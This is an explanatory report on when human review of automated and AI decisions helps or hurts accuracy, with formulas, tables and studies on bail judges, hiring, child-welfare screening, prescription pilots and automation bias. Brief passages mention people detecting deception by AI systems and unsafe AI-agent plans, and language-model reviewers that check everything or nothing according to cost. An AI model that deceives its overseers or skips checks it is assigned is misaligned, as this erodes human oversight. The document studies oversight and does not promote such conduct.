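# When adding human reviewers weakens oversight of AI

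## What does a human reviewer change in an automated decision?

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a computer system's decision before or after it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and online platforms use human review, and governments increasingly require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an earlier count of over forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or some human involvement in them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that by May 2026 US policymakers were choosing human reviewers as a safeguard by default.

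A human reviewer who can correct a wrong automated decision can also change a right one. The usual argument for review, that a person may catch a machine's mistakes, leaves this out. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Crootof and her co-authors call the belief that it does the "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"). Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weakness and overlook the new problems that the combination brings.

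In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending it immediately, but the regulators refused. They argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. According to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company rated none of the cases where physicians and software disagreed above "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings are reassuring about severity, but they don't show whether the physicians improved the results, because a disagreement helps the patient only when the physician is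 right.

### The places a reviewer can take

In the loosest arrangement, the system only advises and a person decides. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they often followed the tool's recommendation.

Under case-by-case approval, the system's decision takes effect only after a person agrees. The Utah pilot started this way. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. In the next phase, they review each renewal soon after the system issues it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a second Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions,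 has three stages of physician review too.

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot correct the errors that the software fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this kind of review for the main US food-benefit program, with AI flagging likely payment errors and staff correcting them. When the AI flagged all the errors it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target; when it flagged 60% of them, 17 did. When unflagged cases also received ordinary review, the same reduction in flagging lowered the number only from 27 to 25.

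Appeals bring in a person only when someone objects, so they catch only the errors that somebody notices and minds. In the Doctronic pilot, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Patients have a reason to complain when the software wrongly refuses a refill, but usually not when it wrongly grants one.

Last, a person can audit a sample of finished decisions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, about 10% of prescription renewals go to random safety review after the first 250 in a drug class. Even a perfect auditor who checks one case in ten will correct only about a tenth of the errors, often after the patient has taken the pills. An audit is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong, which people need to know to judge whether the other kinds of review are worth having.

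Policy documents often use three phrases for these arrangements, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance.

### The net effect on accuracy

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer looks at all of them. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions (the catch rate) and turns a share *f* of the right ones into wrong ones (the false-override rate). Of all decisions, then, *e·c* go from wrong to right and *(1 − e)·f* go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference:

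gain = e·c − (1 − e)·f

Take a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules only 4% of the right decisions, which sounds like a careful person. Over 1,000 decisions the results look like this:

| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 36 | +14 |
| 7.4% | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 2% | 10 | 39 | −29 |

The reviewer raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with the weaker AI and lowers it by 2.9 points with the better one. The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to find and more right decisions to spoil. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even error rate, *e = f/(c + f)*, which here is 0.04/0.54, or about 7.4%. If an organisation upgrades its AI without changing its review process, the AI's error rate can fall below this level, and reviewers who work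 as well as before will then reduce accuracy.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that sending a set of cases to review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the model is. They tested this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their formula gave a break-even point at a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

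Whether review helps depends heavily on which cases the reviewer sees. If the AI with the 2% error rate can mark 50 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and 10 of its 20 errors are among them, the error rate in that group is 20%. The reviewer from the table would correct five of those errors and spoil one or two right decisions, for a net gain of about three correct decisions, compared with a net loss of 29 when reviewing all 1,000. The other ten errors would go unreviewed.

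People who think review never hurts assume, often without noticing, that *f*, the chance that a reviewer spoils a right answer, is zero. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), an economic model of people paid to check AI output, makes this assumption. It gives final accuracy as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that the person catches an error. The simplification is reasonable for a paper about pay but poor for deciding whether to add a reviewer, because actual reviewers do object to right answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. If every objection became a change, review would break even at an AI error rate of about 18.5%, and at lower error rates it would reduce accuracy.

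AI reviewers can have the same problem. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) used the same measure, wrong answers fixed minus right answers broken, for an AI verifier that could overrule a majority vote among candidate answers. When the majority was large, its answer was usually right already, so the verifier had far more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix.

Crootof and her co-authors list roles for a human reviewer that have little to do with correcting errors, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it concerns, and slowing the process down. Someone may reasonably accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for these benefits, and the formula gives the size of that loss.

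### When one kind of error costs more

Errors seldom do equal harm, though the calculation so far has counted them equally. Let *A* be the harm from an error the reviewer removes and *B* the harm from an error the reviewer creates. The gain becomes *e·c·A − (1 − e)·f·B*, and the break-even error rate becomes *f·B/(c·A + f·B)*.

The error rate above which human review reduces losses depends on which decisions the reviewer checks. Suppose the same reviewer works for a bank that loses ten times as much by passing a fraudulent payment as by stopping a genuine one. If the reviewer checks payments the machine has *passed*, catching a fraudulent payment saves ten units and stopping a genuine one costs one, so review reduces losses once more than 0.8% of the passed payments are fraudulent. If the reviewer checks payments the machine has *blocked*, releasing a genuine payment saves one unit and releasing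 a fraudulent one costs ten, so review reduces losses only when more than 44% of the blocks are mistakes.

The salmon study has the same asymmetry. The study assumes, for illustration, that a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm three and a review one. Even with a reviewer who never errs, checking a day the model classifies as safe is worthwhile only if the chance that the classification is wrong exceeds 1%. For a day classified as dangerous, the threshold is 33%.

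Whether review is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. Review lowers the expected loss only if the software's chance of error exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error. If reviewers leave 3% of entries wrong and a check costs 2% as much as an error, the software must be wrong more than 5% of the time before checking is worthwhile. Because this break-even rate changes with the cost of an error, a single confidence threshold for all cases is hard to defend.

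### Veto-only review and override power

The bank's two piles correspond to two kinds of authority. Under veto-only review, a person can block what the machine allows but cannot release what it blocks. With override power, the person can reverse either decision. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the underlying theory in the 1980s for organisations that screen proposals. They called an organisation a "hierarchy" if it accepts a proposal only when everyone approves it, and a "polyarchy" if it accepts a proposal when anyone does. Hierarchies accept fewer bad proposals than polyarchies but also reject more good ones.

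Suppose an attack gets past the machine 5% of the time and past the person 20% of the time, and that the two fail independently. If both must approve, the attack succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If either can approve, it fails only when both refuse, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. The approval rule also affects how often genuine requests are refused. Suppose the machine refuses 2% of them and the person 10%.

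| Arrangement | Attacks that succeed | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 2% |
| Veto-only review (both must approve) | 1% | 11.8% |
| Person can release blocked cases (either can approve) | 24% | 0.2% |
| Person has the last word on every case | 20% | 10% |

The same person makes the system five times harder to attack or nearly five times easier, depending on what the organisation authorises them to do. In the bottom row, the person can override the machine in every case. The system then handles both attacks and genuine requests worse than the machine alone, because the person judges both less accurately than the machine does.

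Choosing among the other rows requires weighting the columns. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds the share of good proposals refused to κ times the share of bad ones accepted, where κ is the odds that a proposal is bad multiplied by how much worse it is to accept a bad proposal than to refuse a good one. Lower totals are better. With these invented figures and one request in 1,000 an attack, letting the person release blocked cases is best if a successful attack is less than about 95 times as bad as a refused genuine request. Veto-only review is best above roughly 2,450 times, and the machine does best with no reviewer between those two values.

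All of this assumes that the machine and the reviewer fail independently, but safeguards often share a weakness. If the reviewer reads the same forged document that fooled the machine, both may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the machine also gets past the reviewer, and veto-only review lets through 5% of attacks, the same as the machine alone. It cannot do worse, because the reviewer cannot overturn the machine's refusals. If the reviewer can also release what the machine blocked, at least 20% of attacks succeed however good the machine is, because anyone who can deceive the reviewer gets in.

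People still often want a human who can approve what the software has refused. A patient whom the Doctronic software turns down can get a free video consultation with a doctor, which is the valuable part of the arrangement for someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets.

### Why the two rates do not stay fixed

A reviewer's *c* and *f* can change, and they are linked. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the link with signal detection theory, which separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the *response criterion*, the readiness to give one answer over the other. A manager who tells reviewers to be tougher on the AI shifts their criterion, so they catch more errors (higher *c*) but also spoil more right decisions (higher *f*). To raise *c* without raising *f*, reviewers have to get better at telling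 right decisions from wrong ones, for instance because they have more time, or information that the machine lacked.

Workload reduces that ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to how much material bears on the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that even well-motivated supervisors can judge only so much. It also gives an example in which harmful approvals rise by half because AI tools triple the applications reaching an agency while better screening only halves its error rate.

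*Flow-by-Flow* notes from earlier research that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the share of errors they catch tends to fall as the AI improves. Pay can also discourage checking, because a reviewer who approves everything from an excellent AI still produces accurate work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on measured accuracy, the cost of keeping the reviewer attentive grows without limit as the AI's errors vanish. Checking less may even be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers a list of prices that made a full check worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, and nearly all of them checked everything or nothing, switching close to that point. Those reviewers were copies of a language model, but a human can make the same calculation.

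If the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 20%, and they still wrongly override 4% of its correct decisions, the AI must be wrong more than 16.7% of the time for review to reduce errors, up from 7.4%.

Catch rates may also change within minutes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no outward sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern holds, an average catch rate would not show that reviewers are much more alert right after a visible failure than they are soon afterwards.

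An attacker looks for the kind of case that a reviewer lets through and sends more of it. Getting past a safeguard by deceiving or pressuring the person who operates it is called social engineering, and a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes doesn't apply to it. The 20% in the attack example would hold only until the attackers had practised.

### Harms outside the formula

Review can also do harm that *c* and *f* don't measure. For example, an organisation may drop other safeguards because a person is present. The EDPS warns that operators of a system and the people it affects may both assume that a human will inevitably notice anything odd. Suppose the organisation in the attack example loosens the machine's settings because of that assumption, and 30% of attacks pass it. Veto-only review then lets through 6% of attacks, more than the strict machine did alone.

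Human review also delays decisions, the correct ones as well as the wrong ones. When a refill is late, the delay itself harms the patient.

Reviewers can also lose skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models professionals who learn from handling an AI's failures and lose ability when they stop engaging. A more reliable AI gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they must work through a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent. In the model, radiologists would have to do this for more than nine in ten cases, so the AI would save little of the labour it was meant to save.

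The wrong person may also be blamed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many set-ups fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law can then make the reviewer a scapegoat. A contract can prevent some of this. Utah's contract for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. It also bars the company from using its user terms to disclaim legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

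## How often do reviewers correct an AI, and how often do they overrule it wrongly?

Few studies report a reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate. Most measure how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together, which is enough to tell whether the person improved the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

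On average, combinations of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Both figures are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

A firm that already employs people and is thinking of buying software wants to know whether its staff would do better with it, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "augmentation". A firm that already has the software and is thinking of adding a reviewer needs to know whether the two together would do better than the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for a combination that does better than either the human or the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together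 69%, so the combination was 14 points more accurate than the people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone.

The same experimenters repeated the set-up with bird identification. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. Since the AI was wrong in 27% of cases, a gain of 17 points means that people corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the hotel task, people must have replaced at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

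The pooled results show the same reversal. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, outperforming the people by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. The 0.54 loss is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to add a reviewer to an AI that already outperforms its reviewers.

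The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as reviewers of automated decisions normally do, and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor predictor of results in any one workplace.

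### Letting people adjust an estimate

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could take estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. To isolate the effect of being allowed to intervene, the study let some participants change the estimate and required others to submit it as it stood.

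Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its estimates, and seven percentage points more often when they could. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks.

These people changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they failed to focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the others, and their adjustments to the badly wrong estimates were smaller. It is hard to see how they could have known where the model had gone wrong, since they had no special expertise, received no feedback and had the same nine facts about each student as the model.

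*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the experimenters' summary for lawyers on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a trade-off between adoption and accuracy that depends on the reviewer's expertise and information. If staff would otherwise ignore a good model, getting them to use it may be worth losing 0.6 of a percentile rank in accuracy.

### Judges and hiring managers

Professionals often know things the software doesn't, which should make their overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

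A strict judge will see less misconduct than the algorithm simply by releasing fewer people. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that any difference in misconduct came from whom they released. Because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, the economists estimated it from the records of judges who released nearly everyone in a given risk group. This is reasonable because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

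By this measure, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates would not identify them. They differed in how they used private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

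It is hard to limit overrides to skilled judges because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, even with about 600 cases per judge. Public pressure doesn't seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow advice to detain, with little change in misconduct.

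A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed a judge a risk score in a random selection of cases, using a different score from the one Angelova and her colleagues studied. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the score and 25% when the judge had. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and following it every time would have made them worse. The results of the two studies may differ partly because of their methods. The Wisconsin trial used the recommendations as given, which were often harsher than the judge's decisions, while Angelova and her colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing.

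Rates of disagreement vary widely from place to place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges in a Utah trial of the same score were harsher than the score. In 46% of cases, they set cash bail although the score they were shown favoured release. By contrast, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that users of a prison risk tool in Catalonia agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct.

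Hiring managers resembled most of the bail judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whom they liked. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, for example, counted as an exception, and the 445 managers made on average 22% of the possible exceptions. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, since turnover was expensive and half of all completed jobs lasted 99 days or less.

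Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 26% at workplaces with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. The economists could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicant had turned the job down. They therefore also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one and then hired in a later month. These applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red hires. In the firms that measured output, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers.

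### What the child-welfare screeners knew

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewers noticed when the software was wrong. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. A technical fault, discovered later, fed wrong inputs into the calculation, often zeros where the records contained information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done when the displayed score was wrong.

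When the software displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher than that shown, and around 30% otherwise. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the children whose risk the software had understated, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had evidently picked out families who needed attention.

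The workers were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. They rejected 43% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all mandatory cases. The difference is modest, though the approval rule may have discouraged them from objecting.

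The workers had heard the call, so they had information that the software lacked. They could also check the county's records for the correct history that the faulty calculation had missed. And they had learned to judge cases before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the software was introduced would do as well.

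The case is good evidence that people with their own sources can catch a data fault. It doesn't show that they would improve on a score that worked properly, because the study did not compare their decisions with that score used alone. The participants in the Swiss experiment had no second source, and most of the bail judges had one but used it badly.

### When advice helps, harms or should give way to automation

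*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how much it matters when a person's information overlaps with the AI's. The model assumes that people treat the AI's advice as independent confirmation even when it rests on evidence they have already seen. For example, a hotline worker who finds an old abuse report, and then sees a high score that resulted from the same report, may count the report twice.

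Let *h* be the precision of the person's own information (one divided by the variance of its error), *a* that of the AI's, and *b* that of the background knowledge about such cases. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected squared error is 1/(*b* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*b* + *a*) for the AI alone. For the person with advice, writing *T* for *b* + *h* + *a*, it is

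1/T + 2λa/T²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. If *λ* is below one half, advice always improves on the person's unaided judgement. Above one half, weak advice does harm, because it adds little beyond what the person already knew and makes them too sure of it. Setting *b* equal to *h* gives these results, with the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's:

| Share of the AI's information the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
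|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | below 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| 67% | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

A person who knows much that the AI doesn't remains useful even when the AI is twice as precise, but one who mostly knows the same things becomes a burden almost as soon as the AI overtakes them. In the model, full automation always becomes the better choice eventually if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. That conclusion depends on the double-counting, because someone who weighed the AI's advice correctly would never make the result worse and would improve it whenever they knew something the AI did not.

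The overlap can also change. If Allegheny County fed recordings of the calls into its software, the hotline workers would lose part of their advantage over it, even if they did their jobs just as well as before.

### Has stronger AI changed the balance?

So far, stronger AI has not removed the loss from combining people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The earlier shortfall was 0.23, and the margins of error overlap, so the loss may not have grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different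 parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways.

A better AI leaves fewer errors for people to find, and people may miss most of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that included fact-checking, reasoning and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the participants 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between the two answers according to their confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

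*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out how often reviewers correct an AI and how often they overrule it wrongly. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions chosen to be hard for AI. The table shows what would have happened if the majority answer of three people had always replaced the AI's.

| AI model and help given to people | Catch rate | False-override rate | Change in accuracy against the AI alone |
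|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 37% | 24% | −2.8 points |
| Sonnet, people saw its three likeliest answers | 21% | 16% | −3.6 points |
| Gemini, no help | 36% | 22% | −1.0 point |
| Gemini, people worked through subtasks with it | 22% | 11% | +1.1 points |

Seeing the AI's suggestions made people less likely to correct its errors and also less likely to overrule its right answers. With Gemini, the second effect was larger, and people and the AI together did slightly better than the AI alone. Reviewers with the rates in the last row would still help only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans for AI agents. Their accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 85% with Gemini's subtasks.

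Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and people's advantage was relatively large in detecting deception by AI systems. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two.

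## Why do reviewers approve what they have not examined?

In most of the experiments above, people considered each case before they accepted or changed the AI's answer. At work, some reviewers rubber-stamp decisions, approving them without examining them. Employers often blame over-reliance on the machine and respond with training. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "over-reliance" obscures several mechanisms, and that training and new procedures do not address all of them. A reviewer may defer to the machine, tire during a long shift, stop expecting errors, lose the skill to recognise them, or have nothing to gain by checking.

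### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated recommendation, or to do nothing because none was given, despite other available evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

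Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. These misses are called errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

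The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Believing that it missed about one event in five gave them good reason to watch the gauges, so telling reviewers that an AI is fallible may not do much. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that almost all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

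Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aid acting alone would have been right on 88, so the students improved on it by only 0.7 events. They corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors but failed to carry out about five of its 88 correct instructions. That is a catch rate of 47% and, if each failure counts as an override, a false-override rate of 5.6%. These rates give a break-even error rate of 10.7%, just below the aid's actual error rate of 12%.

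### Long watches and rare errors

People also miss things when no machine is advising them. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals late in their shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one small step per second and occasionally took a double step. Over the two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

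In Mackworth's experiments, most of the decline in detection came early, so shortening a shift from eight hours to six would not avoid it. But his signals were brief and left no trace, so the result applies better to someone monitoring a live system than to someone working through a queue of documents, who can pause or look again. The decline also differs from alert fatigue, in which false or unimportant warnings teach people to ignore warnings in general.

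Even an alert reviewer misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on images without one, which is a sensible way to save time if most searches find nothing.

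If reviewers missed an AI's errors at the same rates, improving the AI would help less than its own accuracy suggests. Cutting its error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, would reduce the errors that survive review only about fivefold, from 1.6% of decisions to 0.3%. Final decisions would still be better than before, so the rare-target effect is a poor reason to keep a worse AI.

### Skill that fades without practice

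Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described another problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal running, but automation has taken away the practice that maintains that skill. Bainbridge did not test this argument with an experiment. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, applies it to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

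The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done *without* the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

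A fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the software caused it. The patients differed between the two periods, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting they had got used to, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

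How much practice would prevent such a loss? *The Institutional Window*, the model of professionals who learn from an AI's failures, gives the share of cases that people must work themselves as

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

People learn from failures, but their skill fades when they don't use it. If they learn ten times as fast as their skill fades, they must work half of the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

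The basic model assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. The paper also considers the case where such a check teaches a fifth as much as a failure does. The required share then falls to 26% for the weaker AI and 32% for the better one, so a better AI still requires more practice, but only slightly more. Reviewers may therefore keep most of their skill if they work through the AI's correct answers, but they get no practice if they just click "approve".

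### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A skilled, rested reviewer may still decide that checking is not worth the effort. Suppose that a check takes effort the reviewer values at one dollar and catches 60% of errors, and that the employer pays the reviewer 50 dollars per error caught. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, a check earns an average of 0.6 × 50 × *p*, or 30*p* dollars, which exceeds one dollar only if more than 3.3% of decisions are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer loses an average of 70 cents per check.

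The employer could raise the bonus to 167 dollars per catch, which would cost only about a dollar per decision because catches are rare. But an employer often cannot tell whether the reviewer corrected the AI's answer or the AI was already right. If the employer can reward only correct final decisions, the reviewer gets paid for nearly every decision, whether or not they checked it. Checking then raises the chance of payment only slightly, so the payment must be large enough to make that slight increase worth a dollar of effort.

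| AI error rate | Average earnings from a one-dollar check at $50 per catch | Payment per correct decision needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.00 | $17 |
| 3.3% | $1.00 | $50 |
| 1% | $0.30 | $167 |
| 0.1% | $0.03 | $1,667 |

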